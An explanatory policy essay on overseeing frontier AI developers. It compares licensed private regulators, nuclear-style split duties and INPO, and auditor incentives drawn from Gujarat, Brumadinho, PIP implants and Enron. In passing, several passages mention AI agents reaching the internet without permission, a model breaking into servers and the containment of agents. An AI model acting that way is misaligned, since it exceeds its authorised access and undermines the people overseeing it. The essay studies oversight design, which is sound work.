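Proponents would deter leniency by threatening to revoke licences. A private regulator can gain some market share by being lenient, but Hadfield points out that it loses all of its share if the government revokes its licence. Its competitors also have a reason to report it. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely than public ones to be captured by the industry, and perhaps less so, because their budgets would not depend on politicians.

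Under Ball's proposal, if a private body loses its licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body with a reputation for leniency, since another client's accident could end its own protection. Ball admits this is a blunt instrument.

The threat of losing its licence deters an auditor more when the government is more likely to carry it out. Suppose leniency earns an auditor an extra $5 million a year, while losing its licence would cost it $50 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence in a given year is above 10%. To keep the chance that high, the government has to detect leniency fairly often and be willing to revoke the licence when it does.

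A government can detect a poor private regulator most easily where failures are common and visible. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the government can see this without understanding the software. It can't compare regulators by counting biological attacks, because a single attack would be a catastrophe and a long period without one would prove little. It would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which requires some of the expertise that private regulators were meant to supply because the government lacked it. Hadfield accepts that governments would need technical staff, but expects them to need fewer or different staff than if they regulated developers directly. That seems plausible for cars, but much less so for the catastrophes that make AI a high-risk technology.

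The government may also be unwilling to revoke an auditor's licence. If one of three auditors lost its licence, two leading developers would have no auditor, and the other two auditors might not have the staff to take them on. The government would then have to stop those developers' work or let it continue without an audit. Under Ball's scheme, the auditor's innocent clients would also lobby hard against revocation. Suspensions and licence conditions would be easier to impose, but auditors would fear them less.

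Hadfield and Clark themselves discuss two failures of this kind of oversight. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies gave good ratings to very risky investments, while the law shielded them from liability and no public body formally supervised them. US aviation officials relied on Boeing to do much of the safety certification of its 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments must pay for proper supervision. In The Dispatch, Leicht draws the harsher lesson that the rating agencies faced serious scrutiny only after the catastrophe. He adds that the threat of financial loss may not restrain developers who believe they are about to transform the world. Like Cordelli, he fears that outsourcing will erode the state's expertise, so he would accept private auditors only if the state built up that expertise at the same time.

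Another remedy is for a public agency, rather than the developer, to choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives this approach some support, and Brundage and colleagues would already require someone other than the developer to pay at AAL-3. Assigning auditors would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce new methods, although auditors could still compete for the agency's assignments. But so few companies develop the most capable models that competition for their business would probably be weak anyway, so assignment looks like the better choice for those models. Regulatory markets are better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary products.

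### What the US Constitution allows

Giving private organisations binding power also raises a legal problem in the United States. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a large majority of coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The court objected that the law gave private people power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies may therefore assist a federal agency if the agency makes the final decision.

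The court applied this rule again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies for a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, among others. A private non-profit company administers the fund and estimates how much the fund will need each quarter, which largely determines what the telephone companies pay. The challengers complained that the FCC approved these estimates almost automatically. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It reasoned that the company is subordinate to the FCC, must follow its rules and cannot make policy, and that the FCC can revise the estimates.

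The horseracing cases concern a private body with much more power. In 2020 Congress put a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even one it thought unwise. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking arrangement. But it objected that the authority could investigate and punish people without enough control by the FTC. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, partly because the FTC can review the authority's penalties. Days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them, without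 settling whether the authority's enforcement powers are lawful.

California's IVOs should have little trouble with this rule, because they cannot order a developer to do anything. They only give opinions that a court may consider. Ball's private bodies would have more power, since they could withdraw a developer's legal protection, but the developer would have joined voluntarily. A federal version of Hadfield and Clark's scheme would be the most vulnerable. Developers would have to submit to a private regulator that writes rules and collects fines, while the government checked its overall results rather than each decision. But developers could choose their regulator, and none would have to obey a competitor, as the smaller coal producers had to.

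Congress could reduce the risk by copying how the United States regulates stockbrokers. Hadfield compares her private regulators to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules. Even so, an appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision. If the same reasoning applied to AI, an agency would have to approve each private regulator's rules and review its most serious penalties before they took effect, which would make the scheme somewhat slower.

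These limits apply to Congress. A state that gave private auditors binding power would mostly have to satisfy its own constitution, and some states strictly limit such delegation. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a campaign against boll weevils.

The constitutional rule mainly protects regulated companies, so it does little about lenient auditors, whom developers have no reason to challenge in court. *Consumers' Research* also suggests that an agency can keep final legal authority even if it rarely changes what the private body proposes. An agency overseeing AI could therefore satisfy the courts while approving every audit it received.

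## The case that developers and the state have separate duties

Supporters of a fourth position think developers have a duty of safety and the state has a duty of oversight, and that neither discharges the other's duty by performing its own. Nuclear law has divided responsibility this way for decades. The cases for developers, for a public body and for licensed auditors all address who should oversee AI, but supporters of the fourth position think that question offers a false choice between private and public responsibility.

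### Two responsibilities in nuclear law

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that sets safety standards for nuclear technology. The first principle in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) puts "the prime responsibility for safety" on whoever is responsible for a facility, usually the company licensed to operate it. The company keeps this responsibility for the facility's whole lifetime, and it "cannot be delegated". As with non-delegable duties in the courts, the company may hire contractors but remains responsible for safety. A footnote adds that an operator without a licence is still responsible, which would matter for AI because American developers have no licences.

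The second principle requires governments to set up and maintain "an independent regulatory body". The regulator needs legal authority, competent staff, enough money and freedom from undue pressure. It must also inform and consult the public, including people who live near a facility. A government that runs a reactor itself still needs a regulator, which must be separate from the branch that runs the reactor.

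States can mostly choose whether to adopt these principles, but the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a treaty that binds the states that join it. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each state must set national safety requirements, ban anyone from operating a plant without a licence, inspect the plants, and enforce the rules, if necessary by suspending or revoking a licence. These are four of the five functions of oversight. The state must also keep its regulator separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. Article 9 connects the two duties by requiring the state to ensure that "prime responsibility" for safety rests with the licence holder, and to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that the licence holder meets it.

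There are good reasons not to let an operator shift its duty to the state. Its staff are in the control room day and night, while inspectors see only part of what happens. If a regulator's approval transferred responsibility, an operator that knew of a defect the inspectors had missed would have less reason to fix it. The regulator would also have a reason to play down problems, because any accident would be its own failure.

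The state cannot shift its duty to the operator either, because a company cannot oversee itself independently. The company also cannot decide for its neighbours that a reactor's benefits justify the danger. The IAEA notes that governments often make such decisions at the highest level.

The state has to take on some of the safety work itself when no other organisation is responsible for a hazard. This can happen with what the IAEA calls an "orphan source", which is radioactive material outside regulatory control, for example because someone has lost, abandoned or stolen it. Governments then have to provide for its control. An AI counterpart might be a dangerous model that people go on using after its developer has gone bankrupt.

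The separate-duties view leaves room for some private overseers. The convention defines a regulatory body by its legal authority to grant licences and regulate plants, and does not require its staff to be civil servants. A state could perhaps give this authority to a private organisation that was truly independent of the operators. But it could not count a developer's internal controls, or an auditor the developer had chosen, as fulfilling its own duty. The White House accord commits its signatories to a responsibility for safety that they already had, and does not change the government's duty. A developer that gives officials early access to a model also remains responsible for what the model does.

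The convention is better at assigning duties than at enforcing them. States report on their own compliance, other states review the reports in confidential debates, and the remedy for a disagreement is consultation. Japan had joined the convention, but its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011. The convention does address risks to people across a border, which a national permit for an AI test would not cover. A state that plans a reactor must consult neighbouring states that the reactor could affect and, if they ask, give them the information to assess the risk themselves, though they cannot veto the plan.

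### How INPO began and what it does

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident wanted stricter public regulation but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit organisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, continued to license and inspect the plants.

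*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest short account of INPO. It considered whether oil companies should copy INPO after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. At the time, INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites belonging to 26 companies.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the site, watching how people worked and how operators handled simulated emergencies. It then spent a week or two writing its report. INPO discouraged box-ticking and shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

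INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and only 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One utility executive said the companies knew "we sink or swim together", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

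The grades also affected the companies' insurance premiums. The companies insured their plants against on-site damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they owned jointly. The insurer could look at INPO's grades and charged the best plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried.

INPO could hire good inspectors because it paid about as much as the industry did. In 2010 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, slightly less than $1 million per reactor, which the companies paid through dues. INPO therefore avoided the recruitment problem many people expect a public AI agency to have.

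Even so, INPO does not perform the state's duty, as the United States makes clear in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC and INPO prepared the report together and published it in May 2026. It includes a separate part by INPO on what the industry does to ensure safety, because the primary responsibility for safety rests with the licence holders.

### Why it worked

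In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees studied roughly the first 15 years of INPO. INPO's reports are confidential, but Rees obtained material from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that runs reactors and must comply with freedom of information law. He describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Rees, each company behaved like an "island unto itself", and many ran a reactor much like a coal-fired power station. They learned from the accident that the worst operator could ruin the best. They also hoped that regulating themselves would spare them stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

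Operators needed more than fear to learn how to run reactors better. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spread a shared idea of what a competent nuclear professional does, and raised its standards as the plants improved. Its board consisted of industry executives, but they rarely overruled the staff. If a plant's managers ignored INPO, it could take the matter to their chief executive, who would soon have to face the other chief executives.

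The case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant is the best evidence of INPO's power, but it also shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the company's officials, but was not satisfied with their response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

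According to the oil spill commission, the episode taught the industry that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But INPO had pressed the company for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, and the executives left only after the closure. Rees concludes that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC's. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants, so a company that defied INPO could expect a visit from the NRC, which had the power to stop it operating.

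The industry's record improved. According to slides by James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, the typical plant went from producing 63% of its potential output to 92%, and from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Neither organisation prevented the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of a reactor vessel. Ellis calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

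INPO did little for the people at risk. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, but the companies refused. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader fought INPO in court for nine years over access to its reports and lost in 1993. Confidentiality probably made plant workers franker with the inspectors, but it also meant that someone living beside a plant that INPO had rated 4 could not learn the rating from INPO.

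### What carries over to AI

After Deepwater Horizon, the oil spill commission recommended a body like INPO for oil companies, but only as a supplement to public regulation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that groups of AI companies can also reduce risks by pooling their expertise. How well this would work depends on how closely AI developers resemble the companies that founded INPO.

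Frontier AI developers are certainly few enough for INPO's method, in which its president reads out the grades to a room of chief executives. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Even *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a forum post, proposes starting with only ten to twelve developers, including the largest Chinese ones.

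AI companies would find it much harder to borrow inspectors from each other than American electricity companies did. Electricity companies traditionally served separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn things worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. Oil & Gas Journal's *The Spill Report* raised the same concern about oil companies, and added that antitrust law worries them more than it worries regulated utilities. An AI version of INPO could rely on permanent staff instead, but companies would then lose many of the chances to learn from each other that made INPO useful. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few companies to inspect, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new private system.

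AI developers also have less to lose from one another's accidents than electricity companies did in 1979. A disaster at one developer could bring strict new laws for all of them, but it may also be good for a competitor's business, because customers who stop trusting OpenAI can switch to Google. Households that distrusted their electricity company in 1979 usually could not switch to another.

A law could make developers share the cost of accidents. Reddy, in a newsletter on AI insurance, explains how the Price-Anderson Act does this for American reactors. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator has to contribute. If a similar law required each of six AI developers to pay up to $2 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, Google would have a financial reason to ask whether OpenAI could contain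 its agents. However, Price-Anderson also limits the operators' total liability, so copying it could leave victims to bear the rest of a very large loss.

AI technology changes much faster than nuclear technology. INPO could return to a plant after two years and find the same reactor, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times between visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, argues that the comparison with nuclear energy is attractive because training the most advanced models takes scarce, expensive and physically detectable equipment. Inspectors can more easily identify whom to inspect from this equipment, but they can't tell from it whether a new model is safe.

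Much of INPO's method does not depend on the technology being inspected, though. Its inspectors look at whether employees report problems, how managers respond and whether anyone fixes the cause. Those habits change more slowly than AI models do. Similar inspectors could have examined how OpenAI's staff handled the June alarm without fully understanding the model involved.

An AI developer such as OpenAI would be harder to grade than a nuclear plant. Emergency shutdowns and radiation doses are easy to measure, and nuclear engineers broadly agree on what they mean. AI developers have no comparable measures. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* replies that nuclear power, aviation and medicines also began without a mature science of safety, and that strict standards pushed companies to produce one. This is a good reason not to wait for perfect tests. But INPO's grades worked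 because chief executives believed them, and a developer that got a poor grade on a disputed test could easily blame the test.

An AI company could begin by measuring simpler things, such as how often agents reach the internet without permission and how long staff take to stop a test after an alarm. Companies could use these numbers to compare how well they control their tests, though not to determine how dangerous a model is.

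The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is that AI has no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Lawfare, every major American AI developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. But membership is voluntary, no law gives the forum any powers, and the government does not supervise it. Developers also hold no licence that they could lose for ignoring the forum.

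The government can still threaten AI companies. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A threat like this is less useful to a private inspector than the NRC's powers were to INPO, because nobody can predict what conduct will trigger it or what will end it.

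Even in nuclear power, the government's role in oversight can change. Geiger (2026) reports in *The transformation of the NRC* that the agency's mandate and its relationship with the executive branch changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period of the previous four decades. If the NRC became less willing to close a plant, INPO would lose some of its influence.

Some proposals would give AI a stronger public regulator. Under a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accredited private organisations might eventually help examine developers, but the government "alone imposes every binding consequence". OpenAI, itself a developer, acknowledges in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence.

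Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a different plan, which the White House was reviewing in the summer of 2026. Lawfare describes it as an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and also overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body would take on part of the state's duty, so it would need more independence from the industry than INPO, which helps operators meet their own duty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that FINRA-style proposals rely on industry funding, and that inspectors of AI companies could uncover information vital to national security, something FINRA's examiners have never done.

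A public regulator would also need the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would have to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If developers set up an industry body like INPO alongside such a regulator, a company could ignore both and wait for the deadline to pass.

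## Whether auditors stay honest when the audited company pays them

Most plans for private oversight of AI let the developer choose and pay its auditor, which tempts the auditor to be lenient. Outsiders rarely learn how often auditors are lenient, because finding out requires repeating the audits. Four economists repeated such audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state where private auditors measure factories' pollution.

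### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996 because official inspections seemed to have failed. Each of the more polluting plants had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the plant and to the public regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of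 a textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

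1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to take a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

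Near the end, the colleges also took back-checks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

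Under the new system, this share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them than at those that had, so better auditors cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The research network J-PAL puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

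Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Closure warnings and power cuts made up under 10% of its responses to plants less than 50% over a limit, but over 70% of its responses to plants more than ten times over. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that a public body was likely to punish.

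The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change mattered, but the researchers had not randomised it. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

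Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Plants pay a fixed price, and software now chooses the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). A government-appointed agency certifies the auditors and monitors their work (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*).

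### What honesty costs an auditor

A calculation with invented figures shows why Gujarat's threat to withdraw certificates had so little effect. Suppose an auditor cares only about money and has a contract with an AI developer worth $10 million in profit. If the auditor reports a serious problem, it has a 40% chance of losing the contract. Reporting the problem therefore costs the auditor $4 million on average (0.4 × $10 million).

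If a regulator catches one false report in ten, a $40 million penalty would cost a dishonest auditor $4 million on average (0.1 × $40 million), the same amount that honesty costs. Honesty is more profitable only if the penalty exceeds $40 million.

A small AI evaluator may not have $40 million. If it could pay at most $15 million before going bankrupt, a fine above that amount would not deter it any further. The regulator would instead have to catch more than about 27% of false reports, since 0.27 × $15 million is just over $4 million.

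If auditors are assigned at random and the developer can neither choose nor drop them, the probability of losing the contract over an honest report falls from 0.4 to zero. The auditor then loses nothing by reporting honestly, so in theory even a tiny penalty for dishonesty is enough to keep it honest.

But an auditor can also lie to save work. If an auditor could save $2 million by inventing results instead of running tests, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter it, even with random assignment. Raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in five would halve that to $10 million. Many auditors in Gujarat had evidently been saving work this way, so random assignment without back-checks might have achieved little. The developer could also offer a bribe, which would raise the necessary penalty again.

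Real auditors have other reasons to be honest, including professional pride and concern for their reputation. Duflo and colleagues think reputation may matter more in a market with only a few auditors, where each has more to lose. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without public oversight.

### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable for Vale, the mine's owner, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

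Twice a year, Brazilian mine owners must send the National Mining Agency a signed declaration that each dam is stable, and without one they must stop using the dam. An auditor that refused to sign could therefore shut down part of its client's business, which gave the mining company Vale a strong reason to want a signature.

Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais allege that TÜV SÜD's staff certified the dam despite seeing the danger. They have emails from May 2018 suggesting that Brazilian employees and a German manager knew it was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. They also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, employees noticed that the dam fell short of the required safety factors, then used a faulty new calculation method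 to declare it safe.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the subsidiary followed Brazilian rules, and that nobody has proved a causal link between the declarations and the collapse. The German parent company also denies taking part in issuing them. TÜV SÜD says Brazilian officials inspected the dam two months before the disaster and raised no safety concerns. If that is right, the public inspectors failed too, though their failure would not excuse an auditor who knew more than they did.

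Almost eight years later, the civil court in Munich has not decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable. Two municipalities and 1,456 survivors and relatives of the dead are suing for more than €600 million. They argue that without the declaration, people would have been warned and evacuated. The court must apply Brazilian law, and in May 2026 it heard an expert on what that law requires, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' lawyers.

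The court scheduled three more days of hearings for December 2026 to question engineers. It wants to know what data the German engineer had and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from it, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. One Brazilian engineer testified that the two of them had not discussed technical questions. A ruling is unlikely before 2027.

The criminal cases are also slow. Munich prosecutors began investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager in 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide but had not charged him by December 2026. ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the complaint against him, says in *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit for prosecuting him expires in January 2029. The Brazilian trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026. In April, a higher court let the case against Vale's former chief executive resume,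 according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

An auditor that refuses to sign a false report can lose its client within weeks, while one that signs may not face a judgment for damages for a decade, if ever. That delay weakens the deterrent even when the possible damages are enormous. Brazilian courts have banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country, but only after people had died.

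### PIP breast implants

The German company TÜV Rheinland missed a fraud by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

European law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier that a government designates and supervises. PIP's auditor was TÜV Rheinland, which examined the company's quality-control system and the design documents, which described an approved gel. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that his staff had hidden the evidence before the visits.

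French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud and did everything the rules required.

In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the European Union's highest court ruled that medical device certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it to each country's law to decide when patients could claim damages.

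National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. In 2020, when a health insurer sued over the cost of its members' follow-up operations, the same court held that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts changed direction several times, but in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

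Random assignment alone would not have prevented PIP's fraud, because an auditor that announced its visits and never tested an implant would have seen only what PIP's staff had prepared, even if it had no fear of losing the client. European certifiers must now visit without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the devices, but manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers.

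### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen would therefore have risked losing much more than the audit fee if it had reported honestly.

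Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues use as the model for their proposed body to oversee AI auditors. The board is legally a private non-profit organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them.

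These reforms made careless or dishonest auditors more likely to be caught and punished, but companies still pay their auditors and can replace them. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it.

The inspections seem to have helped. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. He found no such difference before the inspections began.

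Serious problems remain common, however. The board's inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, down from 46% in 2023. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the inspectors choose many audits that look risky, and too little evidence does not mean the accounts were wrong.

Audit firms can also cheat the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff learned from leaks which audits the board planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. PIP had hidden its silicone in much the same way. Gujarat's unannounced back-checks made it harder to prepare for an inspection like this.

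The board survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025 with its legal powers intact. The House voted to move its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC then removed the board's chair and cut its budget for 2026. In January 2026 it named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, who together make up most of the board. An overseer of AI auditors with the same structure would depend just as heavily on the agency above it.

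### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators get their money in several ways. Some are companies that sell tests to developers, so they have the usual incentive to keep clients happy. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR charged OpenAI no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Refusing a fee removes only part of the conflict of interest, because evaluators also need access to developers' models. METR's staff worried about losing that access. In the calculation above, access would take the place of the $10 million contract, and a research group whose work depends on seeing unreleased models might be hurt more by losing access than by losing the contract. The UK institute has a similar problem, since it relies on developers' cooperation.

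A law could give evaluators a right of access, and a public agency could assign them to developers. Evaluators would then have much less to fear from publishing unfavorable findings. California's independence rules, by contrast, let developers choose and pay their auditors. Embedded evaluators would see more than visiting auditors, but they too would need protection against removal by the developer.

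### What evaluators can see and publish

Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give evaluators more access, they usually write a separate contract for each project, and the public rarely sees its terms. Developers can strongly influence when such an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

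A favourable report is hard to interpret because the evaluator may have found nothing wrong, found a problem in an area that the contract excluded, or softened or left out a finding at the developer's request. The investigators at OpenAI disclosed most of their restrictions, but other evaluators may disclose less.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at the lowest of their assurance levels. They want standard terms for audits, so that developers cannot seek out the evaluator who will accept the weakest terms. They would also require evaluators to disclose financial ties to developers, and impose a waiting period on people moving in either direction between the two. Companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the audited company.

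Evaluators need to keep some secrets. A full report on how a model broke into a company's servers could help criminals do the same, and developers have legitimate trade secrets. One solution is to publish a shortened report and send the full version to the developer's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The public still could not judge the full evidence directly, but a regulator could compare the two versions and see whether the developer had removed material because it was embarrassing rather than dangerous.

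### How many evaluators are competent

Probably few organisations could audit a leading AI developer well, but nobody knows how many because no established body accredits them. A full audit needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and the way companies make decisions, and Brundage and colleagues expect that some organisations will have to form teams to cover all of this. They want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly but worry that quality will suffer.

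The shortage would make it harder to copy Gujarat's system, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An AI regulator would have few replacements for an auditor that did poor work. Annual reassignment would also waste much of what an auditor had learned about a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complicated audits, such as those of financial accounts, and the same is probably true of AI audits.

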